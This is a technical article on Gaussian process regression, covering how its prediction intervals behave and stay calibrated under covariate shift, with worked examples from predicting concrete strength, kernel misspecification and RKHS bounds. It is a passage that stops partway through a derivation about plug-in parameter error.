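# Gaussian process uncertainty under covariate shift: calibration and the benchmarks that test it

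## Gaussian processes, covariate shift and calibration

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. In regression, a modeller uses a GP as the prior and updates it with measured data to get a predicted value and a variance at every possible input. The variance gives an error bar, which is often why modellers choose a GP over a method that returns only a predicted value.

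Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs changes between training and use but the relation between input and output stays the same. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so a calibrated 95% interval contains the outcome 95% of the time. Calibration under covariate shift matters when someone uses a model outside the conditions that produced its training data, for instance to approve a building material based on long-term strength predicted from early tests.

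### Predicting the strength of concrete

The compressive strength of concrete depends on the recipe (the amounts of cement, slag, fly ash, water and aggregate) and on age, because concrete keeps hardening for weeks. Ament and colleagues (2023), in *Sustainable Concrete via Bayesian Optimization*, proposed a GP that predicts strength from recipe and age together. Baten, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *BOxCrete*, trained that model on 533 measurements from 123 mixes, at ages of 1, 3, 5, 14 and 28 days. The measured strengths range from below 1 to 16 ksi (thousand pounds per square inch; 1 ksi is about 6.9 MPa).

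The prior comes first. As Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the textbook chapter *Regression*, define it, a GP gives the function values at any finite set of inputs a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function $m(x)$ and a kernel $k(x,x')$ specify it completely. The mean function is the guess before any data, often simply a constant. The kernel is the covariance between the function values at two inputs. A common choice is the squared exponential,

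$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{|x-x'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where the signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ sets how far the function strays from its mean and the length-scale $\ell$ sets how far correlation reaches. Two inputs one length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and at two length-scales it is down to 0.14. This kernel is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the difference between the inputs and treats a given step alike wherever it occurs.

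Concrete strength climbs steeply in the first days and then levels off, so a stationary kernel on age fits it poorly. Baten and colleagues therefore replace age with its logarithm, which stretches the early days and compresses the later ones, and apply stationary kernels to the result. Their kernel is the sum of two parts. One depends only on log age and describes the curve that all mixes roughly share, and the other depends on recipe and log age and describes how mixes differ. They also add artificial observations of zero strength at the moment of casting, a physical constraint that the kernel does not contain.

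Then come the data. Each measured strength $y_i$ is the function value at its input $x_i$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$. Conditioning the prior on $n$ such measurements gives another Gaussian at any new input $x_*$, with mean and variance

$$\mu(x_*) = m(x_*) + \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} (\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{m}),$$

$$v(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{k}_*.$$

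Here $\mathbf{y}$ is the list of measured strengths and $\mathbf{m}$ the list of prior means at the same inputs. $K$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, $\mathbf{k}_*$ is the list of kernel values between the new input and each training input, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The first formula adds to the prior mean a weighted sum of the differences between the measured strengths and their prior means. Measurements at inputs that correlate strongly with $x_*$ tend to get large weights, and the inverse matrix reduces the weight of measurements that are noisy or that repeat one another. The second formula is the prior variance minus the reduction due to the measurements.

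The result $v(x_*)$ is the posterior variance, the remaining uncertainty about the function. A new test specimen also carries measurement noise, so its predictive variance is $v(x_*) + \sigma_n^2$, and the 95% prediction interval is

$$C(x_*) = \mu(x_*) \pm 1.96\sqrt{v(x_*) + \sigma_n^2}.$$

The measured values $\mathbf{y}$ appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance, so for fixed kernel parameters and noise, the width of the interval depends on where the measurements are but not on their values. A made-up but plausible example with a single measured mix has a prior mean of 6 ksi, a prior standard deviation of 3, noise of 0.5, and a correlation of 0.9 between the measured mix and the new one. If the measured strength is 8 ksi, the prediction for the new mix is 7.8 ± 2.9 ksi. If the measured strength is 16 ksi, which is more than three standard deviations above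 the prior mean and a strong hint that the prior is wrong, the prediction moves to 14.8 ksi but the interval is still ± 2.9 ksi.

Outputs affect the width indirectly, because modellers usually fit the kernel parameters to them. Baten and colleagues do this by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to the training outputs. But this fitting uses only source data, and afterwards the width at a new input depends on the kernel and the positions of the training inputs. The variance generally grows with distance from those positions. This growth follows from the prior, without using any outcomes from the new region.

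By the same formula, adding measurements to a GP with fixed parameters can only reduce its variance, whether or not its predictions are any good. As Baten and colleagues enlarged their training set in six phases, the bands of ± 2 standard deviations at 28 days shrank from between 0.8 and 2.4 ksi on either side to between 0.2 and 1.3 ksi for most points. They take this as a sign of better generalisation, but their two performance scores, $R^2$ and root-mean-square error, measure only the predicted mean and would be the same for bands of any width. They also chose their test mixes at random, so even a count of how many outcomes fell inside the bands would have given little information about unfamiliar concrete.

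### Covariate shift, extrapolation and conditional shift

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, or covariates, between the source distribution, which generates the training data, and the target distribution, on which the model is tested or used. The relation between input and output stays the same. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a book on a method that sizes intervals from errors on held-out data, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) define the source as $p_S(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ and the target as $p_T(x)\,p(y \mid x)$.

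That definition covers two situations that differ greatly for a GP, and data on concrete strength show both. The standard public dataset, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Concrete Compressive Strength* (2007), has 1,030 rows, each with seven ingredient amounts, an age between 1 and 365 days and a measured strength. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) splits it in two ways.

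In the milder split, each row joins the source with a probability that falls as age rises, and the remaining rows form the target. Old concrete is rare in the source and common in the target, but both sets include concrete of every age. The shift therefore stays within the region the source covers, although the model has fewer source measurements where most of the target lies.

In the harsher split, the source is all concrete up to 28 days old and the target is all older concrete. Predicting the target requires extrapolation, which means predicting at inputs outside the region where the source has data. This is still covariate shift, because concrete hardens by the same law in both groups, but the source has no observations of the shared relation $p(y \mid x)$ at the target ages. Many strength curves agree up to day 28 and diverge afterwards. The source data can't distinguish between them,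 so the GP's predictions after day 28 depend on how its prior weights them.

Conditional shift, unlike covariate shift, is a change in $p(y \mid x)$. Baten and colleagues give an example when they warn that their model may not work on materials that differ from those in the training set. Suppose a supplier delivers a less reactive slag. The recipe lists the same kilograms of the same ingredients, so $x$ is unchanged, but the concrete comes out weaker. Because the GP's variance is a function of the recorded inputs and the training inputs, the interval for that recipe is exactly as narrow as before, but it is now centred too high, and nothing in the model's output indicates the error.

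Whether a change is a covariate shift or a conditional shift depends partly on which inputs the modeller records. Baten and colleagues suggest that a later model include the reactivity and particle size of the ingredients among its inputs. In that model, the new slag would be a new value of $x$, and the conditional shift would become a covariate shift, which the variance can at least respond to. The assumption that $p(y \mid x)$ stays fixed therefore depends on the chosen inputs, and it has to be argued from knowledge of the material or the machine because the inputs alone cannot confirm it.

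### Calibration on average and at each input

The simplest calibration test for regression is to measure coverage, the share of test outcomes that fall inside their 95% predictive intervals. It should be close to 0.95. A full check repeats the measurement at other levels, such as 50% and 80%, as *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof, 2025) does. Coverage has to be read together with interval width, because an infinitely wide interval always contains the outcome.

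Coverage over a test set is an average, and averages can hide things. Imagine a test set made of equal numbers of young and old specimens. The intervals contain the outcome for every young specimen and for 90% of the old ones. Overall coverage is

$$0.5 \times 1.00 + 0.5 \times 0.90 = 0.95,$$

a perfect score, although the intervals are right for neither half: too wide for the young concrete and too narrow or badly placed for the old. Now let the mixture change, so that nine specimens in ten are old. Coverage drops to 0.91 with no change in the model or in the concrete. Worse cases are easy to construct. Intervals that never miss on 95% of the inputs and always miss on the remaining 5% also average 0.95, and a target made up entirely of that 5% has a coverage of zero.

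Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, separate the two properties at work here. Average calibration requires the stated frequencies to hold over inputs drawn from one particular distribution. Individual calibration, or calibration at each input, requires them to hold at every $x$ separately. In terms of intervals, write $c(x)$ for the probability that the outcome at input $x$ falls inside $C(x)$. Average coverage on the source and on the target is then

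$$\int c(x)\,p_S(x)\,dx \quad \text{and} \quad \int c(x)\,p_T(x)\,dx.$$

Covariate shift leaves the trained model and $p(y \mid x)$ unchanged, so $c(x)$ is also unchanged and only the weights differ. If $c(x)$ is 0.95 everywhere, the second integral is 0.95 for any target distribution. *Conformal prediction with local weights* (2023) states this implication. *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (2023) adds that a model calibrated only on average may no longer suit the shifted test set, while one calibrated at each input still does. Conditional shift changes $c(x)$ itself, so calibration at each input of the source does not protect against it.

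Nobody can check calibration at each input from data alone. With continuous inputs, a test set holds at most one outcome at any exact $x$, which is not enough to distinguish a coverage of 0.95 from one of 0.6. Zhao and colleagues prove this limit for forecasters that always return the same distribution for the same input, as a trained GP does. If a procedure that examines a finite dataset sometimes certifies such a forecaster as individually calibrated, then there is another data distribution under which the forecaster is badly miscalibrated and the procedure certifies it at least as often.

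The remaining option is to check calibration within groups. Lawal and colleagues divide each test set into bands, by age for concrete, and report the coverage of the worst band beside the average. This would expose the failure in the example of the two halves, but it would miss a failure that cuts across the bands, such as one confined to mixes rich in fly ash at every age. *Scalable Logistic Gaussian Process Density Regression with Kinetic Langevin Sampling* (2026) similarly warns that, in its own checks on galaxy data, good calibration within bins of one input does not establish calibration given all the inputs.

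The other option is to assume something about $p(y \mid x)$, for instance that it changes smoothly with $x$. Zhao and colleagues point out that such assumptions are usually hard to verify and help less as the number of inputs grows. A GP always makes such an assumption, because its prior specifies in detail how the function varies.

### Does the 95% interval hold on the target?

When a GP trained on source data is used on target inputs that follow a different distribution, its 95% interval may no longer contain 95% of the outcomes, even though $p(y \mid x)$ is unchanged.

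A Gaussian process (GP) stays calibrated under covariate shift if its prior is right, meaning that the true function is a draw from the GP with the kernel, parameters and noise that the model uses. The posterior is then the exact conditional distribution of the function given the data, so the 95% interval contains the outcome with probability 0.95 at every input, near the training data or far from it. The target distribution doesn't affect this, provided the choice of target inputs does not depend on the unseen outcomes. The common view that GPs "provide well-calibrated predictive distributions", which van der Lende and colleagues repeat, is correct under these conditions.

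The probability of 0.95 is an average over all the functions that the prior could have produced, but a user faces only one of them. Errors at neighbouring inputs are correlated. If a concrete turns out stronger at 60 days than the GP predicted, it will probably be stronger than predicted at 90 days too. On a single extrapolation task, a GP with a correct prior can therefore cover nearly all of the target outcomes or rather few, and its coverage averages 95% only over many such tasks.

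If the prior is wrong, a Gaussian process's intervals are not guaranteed to have their stated coverage. *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (Capone, Hirche and Pleiss, 2023) notes that GP uncertainty estimates can be miscalibrated in practice and do not satisfy frequentist guarantees, which hold for a fixed true function without assuming that it came from the prior. Real data, such as measurements of concrete, are not generated by a GP with a squared exponential kernel. Dense training data can outweigh a poor prior, at least for the mean, but beyond the data the prior determines both the centre and the width of the interval.

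Across seven engineering datasets, Lawal and colleagues found that nominal 95% GP intervals covered an average of 93% of outcomes after a random split, 87% when the source and target data differed but overlapped, and 70% under the hardest shift. The 70% average combines five extrapolations with two changes of regime, in which $p(y \mid x)$ changed. For all eleven methods in the comparison that always return an interval, including the GP, coverage was further from 95% in the extrapolations than in the changes of regime.

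## Predicting how the posterior variance behaves away from the data

The width of a GP's intervals does not depend on outcomes from the new region, so a modeller can calculate in advance how much they will widen away from the training data. An example with a single measurement shows how this works and how a widened interval can still miss the outcome.

### The variance around one measurement

Take one input variable, a prior mean of zero and the squared exponential kernel, also known as the RBF (radial basis function) kernel. The signal variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.01. The only measurement, $y_1$, is at the origin, and the new input is at distance $d$ from it. The matrix $K + \sigma_n^2 I$ is then just the number 1.01, and the general formulas reduce to

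$$\mu(d) = \frac{e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}}{1.01}\,y_1, \qquad v(d) = 1 - \frac{e^{-d^2/\ell^2}}{1.01}.$$

The posterior standard deviation rises from 0.10 at the measurement to 0.48 at half a length-scale, 0.80 at one and 0.99 at two, so most of the growth happens within the first length-scale. The variance depends on the square of the correlation, so it returns to its prior value over a shorter distance than the mean does. At two length-scales, the measurement still contributes 13% of its value to the mean but reduces the prior variance by less than 2%.

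The same happens with any number of measurements if the kernel's correlations vanish with distance, as they do for the squared exponential and Matérn kernels. Far from all the data, every entry of $\mathbf{k}_*$ is close to zero, so the mean returns to the prior mean and the variance to the signal variance. Lawal and colleagues call this reverting to the prior. A large dataset only slightly increases the distance at which it happens. The reduction in variance, $\mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*$, cannot exceed $|\mathbf{k}_*|^2/\sigma_n^2$, because no eigenvalue of the matrix $K + \sigma_n^2 I$ is smaller than $\sigma_n^2$. For 1,000 measurements that all lie at least four length-scales away, this limit is $1000\,e^{-16}/0.01 \approx 0.011$, so they reduce the variance by about 1% at most, however they are arranged.

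The widest interval such a model can produce is therefore $\pm 1.96\sqrt{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_n^2}$, or ±1.97 in this example. For the concrete model with a prior standard deviation of 3 ksi and noise of 0.5, the limit is ±6.0 ksi for any mix at any age.

### A trend that the interval misses

Suppose the true function is the straight line $f(d) = 1.5\,d/\ell$, and the measurement at the origin happens to be 0. The GP then predicts 0 everywhere. Its 95% interval is ±1.58 at one length-scale, which contains the true value of 1.5. At two length-scales the interval is ±1.95, but the function has reached 3.0. The true value lies outside the interval at all distances beyond about 1.1 length-scales, because the line keeps rising while the interval's width levels off.

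Near the origin, the line is not unusual under this prior. The slope of a prior draw has a standard deviation of $1/\ell$ at any point, so about 13% of draws have a slope of at least $1.5/\ell$ in magnitude. The line's value of 3.0 is much less common. It is three standard deviations from the prior mean, and only 0.3% of draws are that extreme at a given input.

With a signal variance of 4, the interval at two length-scales is about ±3.9 and contains the line, but the line leaves the interval at about 2.6 length-scales. The larger variance also fits the measurement less well, since the marginal likelihood of observing 0 is about twice as high with a signal variance of 1 as with 4. This comparison doesn't show whether richer data could identify the signal variance.

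Further measurements of the trend also help little while the parameters stay fixed. Two more points on the same line, −1.5 at one length-scale to the left of the origin and −3.0 at two, make three in a row that rise steadily. The model with signal variance 1 still predicts 0.04 ± 1.94 at two length-scales to the right. The mean has already returned to the prior mean, and the interval misses 3.0 by about as much as before.

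### Why covariate shift cannot break a correct prior

The interval fails to cover the line because the line is a poor match for the prior. A GP with a correct prior is provably calibrated on average under any covariate shift.

If the kernel, the parameters and the noise model are all right, the training outcomes $\mathbf{y}$ and the outcome $y_*$ at any chosen input $x_*$ are jointly Gaussian. Conditioning on $\mathbf{y}$ gives the true distribution of $y_*$, which is Gaussian with mean $\mu(x_*)$ and variance $v(x_*)+\sigma_n^2$. These are the numbers from which the GP builds its interval, so

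$$P\big(y_* \in C(x_*) \mid \mathbf{y}\big) = 0.95 \quad \text{for every } x_*.$$

Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods*, derive the conditional distribution for any finite set of inputs, wherever they lie. Average coverage is therefore 0.95 on any target distribution, including under extrapolation. This holds even if the target inputs depend on the measured outcomes, as when an engineer tests the mixes that the model predicts to be strongest, because the equation already conditions on $\mathbf{y}$. The argument fails if the target inputs depend on unseen outcomes. For example, if a laboratory discards cracked specimens before the one-year test, the remaining specimens are stronger than the posterior implies.

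The argument also applies to models other than GPs. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), a collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Storkey argues that if the inputs determine the outputs through a fixed $p(y \mid x)$, a model of that relation needs no change when the input distribution changes. In the same book, Hansen adds that unlabelled inputs do not improve a correct model whose parameters are separate from those of the input distribution. Knowing the target distribution in advance would therefore not improve a GP with a correct prior. Kanamori and Shimodaira consider models that are too simple to express the true function. Maximum likelihood fitting of these models is heavily biased under covariate shift, because the best simple approximation on the source is usually a poor one on the target.

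Covariate shift therefore exposes existing misspecification. In the example of the line, the interval at two length-scales was wrong from the start, but a test set drawn from around the origin would not have included any points there.

### Where each kind of error appears

Of the assumptions in the proof, the kernel, the signal variance and the noise variance can each be wrong, and the one-measurement model shows where each error does its damage. The GP predicts $w\,y_1$ at distance $d$, with weight $w = e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}/1.01$. If the true signal variance is $\tau_f^2$, the true noise variance $\tau_n^2$ and the true correlation $r(d)$, the variance of the actual prediction error is

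$$(1+w^2)(\tau_f^2+\tau_n^2) - 2w\,\tau_f^2\,r(d).$$

Comparing this with the GP's reported variance gives the true coverage of its nominal 95% interval, averaged over functions and noise. The table shows this coverage for a GP that always uses the squared exponential kernel, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01.

| What is true | At the measurement | $0.5\ell$ away | $\ell$ away | $2\ell$ away |
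|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as assumed | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Noise variance is 0.04 | 67% | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| Kernel is exponential, $r(d)=e^{-d/\ell}$ | 95% | 74% | 90% | 95% |
| Signal variance is 4 | 95% | 69% | 68% | 67% |

If the noise variance is too small, coverage suffers most at the data, so an ordinary random test split would reveal the error, and moving the test inputs away from the data would hide it. If the signal variance is too small, coverage is correct at the measurement but close to two thirds everywhere else, so the model would appear well calibrated on a test set packed closely around the training data until the inputs shifted. The exponential kernel, which produces much rougher functions, harms coverage at intermediate distances. A wrong kernel can therefore give better coverage far from the data than near them, provided that its signal variance is right.

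With more than one measurement the pattern is less consistent, but a kernel that is too smooth still causes problems. *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (2026) reports simulations in which intervals cover substantially less than their stated probability when the assumed smoothness is wrong. The paper's own correction did better than the alternatives, but its coverage was still well below the nominal level under severe misspecification. More data may not remove the error. If unlimited data from the region would distinguish the assumed kernel from the true one with certainty, the difference between the weights the two kernels give to the measurements does not shrink to zero.

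The shape of the noise matters as well as its variance. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock, 2026) considers data in which an unrecorded binary variable determines which of two functions produces each outcome. A GP assumes a single function, so its posterior concentrates on a curve between the two. Suppose, to add some numbers, that the two functions lie 0.5 above and below this curve on 90% of the source inputs, and 2 above and below it on the other 10%. A single noise variance fitted to all the data comes out near the average squared distance, $0.9 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 4 = 0.625$, which gives intervals of about ±1.55. These contain every outcome in the first group and none in the second, so coverage is 90% on the source and zero on a target confined to the second group, even though $p(y \mid x)$ is the same on source and target and the source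 contains plenty of data from both groups.

### One real function

For a single function, such as the strength of concrete, this average guarantee is much weaker.

Without measurement noise, a fixed function is either inside or outside the interval at a given input, so $c(x)$ is either 1 or 0. Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, therefore define coverage for a fixed function as the share of the input space where the interval contains it, weighted by the input distribution. Under this definition, a GP can be perfectly calibrated for one input distribution and have any coverage from 0% to 100% for another, even if the function is a draw from the prior. The immunity to shift then holds only in the sense that nobody can know beforehand where the interval will miss the function.

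Errors at neighbouring inputs are correlated, so how much coverage varies around 95% on a single task depends on how many independent errors the target region can contain. If we roughly model the region as $m$ patches that are covered or missed independently, coverage has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05/m}$, which is 22 percentage points for one patch, 10 for five and 5 for twenty. When a GP with a correct prior extrapolates by a single length-scale, its intervals will usually cover all the target values and occasionally none. One bad result is therefore weak evidence against the prior, but repeated bad results on unrelated problems are much stronger evidence.

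Pion and Vazquez point out that a Gaussian predictive distribution gives some probability to every interval of values, so no single value of the function can prove it wrong. They therefore test averages over inputs, and they find miscalibration even without shift. They fitted a Matérn GP by maximum likelihood to 150 points from the Goldstein-Price function, a standard test problem with two inputs. Its predictions at 1,500 new points from the same distribution were accurate, but its predictive probabilities were poorly calibrated.

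Theory gives little reason to expect better calibration for a fixed function. Pion and Vazquez summarise Hadji and Szabó's result that, when the length-scale of a squared exponential kernel is estimated from the marginal likelihood, the coverage of credible regions for the whole function converges to zero as data accumulate, for a large class of true functions. Extra regularity conditions, combined with wider regions or a modified estimate of the length-scale, can restore coverage. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, expect good calibration only if the function is a draw from the prior, or if the modeller uses the measured values to choose the kernel.

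### A worst-case bound for functions of limited size

Another guarantee applies to a single fixed function and involves no averaging. It assumes a limit on the function's size, as defined by the kernel, instead of assuming that the function is drawn from the prior.

Every kernel defines a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which is a set of functions with a norm. The simplest members are weighted sums of kernel functions, $f = \sum_i \alpha_i k(\cdot, z_i)$ for any finite set of points $z_i$, and the squared norm of such a sum is

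$$\|f\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j\, k(z_i,z_j).$$

The rest of the space consists of the limits of these sums. Functions with a large norm take large values, vary quickly relative to the length-scale, or do both.

For measurements without noise, and a prior mean of zero, Kanagawa and colleagues show in their 2018 review that every function in the RKHS satisfies

$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \le \|f\|\,\sqrt{v(x)}.$$

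The proof starts from the fact that, in an RKHS, the value $f(x)$ equals the inner product of $f$ with the kernel function $k(\cdot,x)$. The prediction $\mu(x)$ is a weighted sum of measured values, so it equals the inner product of $f$ with the sum of the kernel functions at the training inputs with the same weights. The error is therefore the inner product of $f$ with the difference between $k(\cdot,x)$ and that sum. The norm of this difference is exactly $\sqrt{v(x)}$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the bound.

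The bound is also tight, since at each input some function of norm 1 has an error equal to the posterior standard deviation. The posterior standard deviation is therefore both the typical size of the error for draws from the prior and the largest possible error for RKHS functions of norm 1. A band of one standard deviation contains about 68% of a typical prior draw and the whole of every function with norm 1 or less. The noise-free 95% interval, at ±1.96 standard deviations, contains every function with a norm up to 1.96 at every input, so coverage for those functions is 100% under any covariate shift, including extrapolation.

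Using this guarantee requires knowing the norm, and measurements cannot supply an upper limit on it. Any function in the RKHS that is 0 at the origin and 3.0 at two length-scales has a norm of at least 3.03 under the kernel with signal variance 1, well above 1.96. The measurement at the origin is also compatible with the zero function, whose norm is 0. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) proves a sharper version of the bound that locates the missing information. It replaces $\|f\|$ with

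$$\sqrt{\|f\|^2 - \|\mu\|^2},$$

which removes the part of the norm that the fitted curve already accounts for. What remains is the norm of the difference between the true function and the fitted curve. That difference is zero at every training input, so nothing in the source data limits how large it is elsewhere.

Some functions have no finite norm. The bound implies that a function in this RKHS never exceeds its norm in absolute value, since with no data the prediction is zero and the standard deviation is 1. A sloping straight line over an unlimited range eventually exceeds any number, so it lies outside the space. Kanagawa and colleagues explain that draws from the GP prior are also too rough to belong to it, and that for any kernel with an infinite-dimensional RKHS they fall outside with probability one. The worst-case bound therefore does not apply to draws from the prior, which is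 the one case where the probabilistic guarantee holds exactly. The modeller has to decide whether it is more believable that the function has a finite norm or that it is a draw from the prior, and neither assumption can be checked beyond the data.

### When the source still covers the target

The bound applies wherever the target inputs lie. If the source has at least some data wherever the target does, we can also quantify how much the shift reduces accuracy.

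Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, study kernel ridge regression, which picks the function that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 + \lambda \|f\|^2.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method prefers functions with a small norm. The method's solution equals the posterior mean of a GP with the same kernel, zero prior mean and noise variance $n\lambda$, so results about one apply to the other.

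Ma and colleagues measure the shift by the density ratio $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, which expresses how much more likely an input is under the target than under the source. They assume that it never exceeds some number $B$. Without any shift $B$ is 1. They also assume that the true function is in the RKHS. How fast the error falls with more data depends on the kernel's eigenvalues, which say how much prior variance each independent component of the function has. If the $j$-th eigenvalue shrinks like $j^{-2\alpha}$, where a larger $\alpha$ means smoother functions, the mean squared error on the target is at most of order

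$$\left(\frac{\sigma_n^2\,B\,\log n}{n}\right)^{2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}.$$

They prove a matching lower bound, apart from the logarithm: for some pairs of source and target distributions with ratio bound $B$, no method does better in the worst case. $B$ appears in the formula only as a divisor of $n$, so a bounded shift has the same effect on the error bound as reducing the number of measurements from $n$ to $n/B$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $B = 8$, the error bound is four times as high as without the shift, and returning it to its original level would take eight times as many measurements.

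This requires a suitable $\lambda$, but no weighting of the data and no knowledge of the density ratio beyond its maximum. The best $\lambda$ shrinks as $B$ grows, and in the example with $B = 8$ it halves. A strong penalty is tolerable where data are dense, because the data outweigh it, but it flattens the curve where inputs are rare in the source and common in the target. A GP's penalty follows from its noise variance, which the modeller usually sets from source data alone, so it may not suit the target. Ma and colleagues also show that replacing the penalty with a strict limit on the norm can be much worse, even if the limit equals the norm of the true function. In their example, when $B$ grows like $n^{2/3}$, the error under the strict limit never vanishes, while the error of the penalised method still falls as $n^{-2/9}$.

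The density ratio can be unbounded even for mild shifts. For example, if the source inputs are Gaussian with variance 0.9 and the target inputs are Gaussian with variance 1, the ratio grows without limit in the tails. Here Ma and colleagues weight each measurement by the ratio, capped at a maximum, and recover nearly optimal rates if the average squared ratio over the source is finite. Their result requires the kernel's eigenfunctions to be uniformly bounded, an assumption that *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) criticises as hard to verify. That paper also extends the theory to true functions outside the RKHS, which matters for GPs because prior draws are outside it. *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift* (2025) shows that a bounded ratio is also enough for a wider family of unweighted methods that includes kernel ridge regression. Most of these analyses assume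 the ratio is known, as *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out, but in practice it has to be estimated.

In the milder of the two concrete splits by Lawal and colleagues, the ratio is proportional to $e^{1.5z}$, where $z$ is the standardised logarithm of age. It is finite at every age in the data, so the theory for bounded ratios is relevant. In the harsher split, the source has no concrete older than 28 days and the ratio is infinite at every target input, so that theory does not apply. Its results also concern only the error of the predicted mean, so a model with an accurate mean could satisfy all of them and still give intervals that are too narrow.

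### Kernels whose variance keeps growing

The ceiling on the variance is a property of stationary kernels. A non-stationary kernel can assign more prior variance to some inputs than to others, and the simplest example is the linear kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,x\,x'.$$

Prior draws from a Gaussian process with a linear kernel are straight lines with a random intercept of variance $\sigma_b^2$ and a random slope of variance $\sigma_w^2$. The prior variance at $x$ is $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2x^2$, which grows without limit as $|x|$ increases.

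Suppose we measure distance in units of the earlier length-scale, set both variances to 1 and again observe 0 at the origin. The measurement nearly fixes the intercept but gives no information about the slope, so the posterior variance at distance $d$ is $0.0099 + d^2$. The 95% interval contains the line $1.5d$ at every distance. It is ±3.9 at $d=2$, where the line is at 3.0, and ±19.6 at $d=10$, where the line is at 15.

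The posterior variance can still have a ceiling under a non-stationary kernel. The concrete model of Baten and colleagues, for example, applies a stationary kernel to the logarithm of age, which makes the kernel non-stationary in age itself. This delays the variance's return to the prior, since a year is only 2.6 natural-log units from 28 days, but the ceiling is the same.

The linear kernel's growing variance does not prevent overconfident predictions once the data have fixed the slope. Given the same three measurements as before (−3.0, −1.5 and 0, at −2, −1 and 0), the linear kernel predicts 2.98 ± 0.47 at $d=2$, a 95% interval from 2.5 to 3.4. With the same noise variance, the squared exponential kernel predicts 0.04 ± 1.94, or −1.9 to 2.0. The two intervals do not overlap. The linear kernel is right if the trend continues, and the squared exponential kernel is right if the function levels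 off soon after the origin, as the strength of concrete eventually does.

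## Checking the kernel and its fitted parameters

In the example of the rising line, the squared exponential kernel missed the true value partly because its signal variance and length-scale were both fixed at 1, when a modeller would normally fit them to the measurements. Fitting them improves that prediction, but even plentiful source data can leave the width of the interval on the target almost undetermined.

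### Fitting by marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood, or density of the training outputs, depends on the parameters $\theta$ (here the signal variance, length-scale and noise variance), and its logarithm is

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid\theta) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m})^\top A_\theta^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|A_\theta| - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi,$$

where $A_\theta = K_\theta + \sigma_n^2 I$. The first term is strongly negative if the outputs vary in ways that the parameters make improbable. The second penalises parameters that would allow many different sets of outputs, so a larger signal variance raises the likelihood only if the data need it.

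The modeller chooses a kernel family and trial values for its parameters, builds the matrix $A_\theta$ and evaluates the likelihood. An optimiser then changes the parameters until the likelihood stops rising. The modeller puts the resulting estimates into the formulas for the posterior mean and variance as if they were the true values, which statisticians call plugging in.

The three measurements of the line, at −2, −1 and 0, were −3.0, −1.5 and 0, with a noise variance of 0.01. The line reaches 3.0 at $d=2$. The table compares three settings of the squared exponential kernel on these data.

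| Signal variance | Length-scale | Log marginal likelihood | 95% interval at $d=2$ | 95% interval far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −6.80 | 0.04 ± 1.94 | 0 ± 2.0 |
| 16 | 4 | −4.53 | 2.14 ± 1.64 | 0 ± 7.8 |
| 64 | 8 | −4.79 | 2.77 ± 1.22 | 0 ± 15.7 |

The second setting makes the data about ten times as likely as the first does, and its interval contains 3.0. The third setting makes the data nearly as likely as the second does (the ratio is 1.3), but its interval is twice as wide far from the data. The second and third settings both describe functions that are almost straight over the measured range, with similar slopes, so three points on a line give little evidence for one over the other.

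Lalchand and Rasmussen (2019), in *Approximate Inference for Fully Bayesian Gaussian Process Regression*, describe flat ridges along which different combinations of parameters have similar likelihoods. On a ridge, the parameters the optimiser returns depend heavily on where it starts. The likelihood can also have several maxima, and the risk of overfitting rises with the number of parameters.

### The error that plugging in leaves out

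Suppose the kernel family is right and only the parameters are unknown. Write $\mu_\theta$ and $v_\theta$ for the posterior mean and variance with the true parameters, and $\mu_{\hat\theta}$ for the mean with the estimates. The expected squared error of the plug-in prediction is then

$$E\big[(f(x_*)-\mu_{\hat\theta}(x_*))^2\big] = v_\theta(x_*) + E\big[(\mu_{\hat\theta}(x_*)-\mu_\theta(x_*))^2\big].$$

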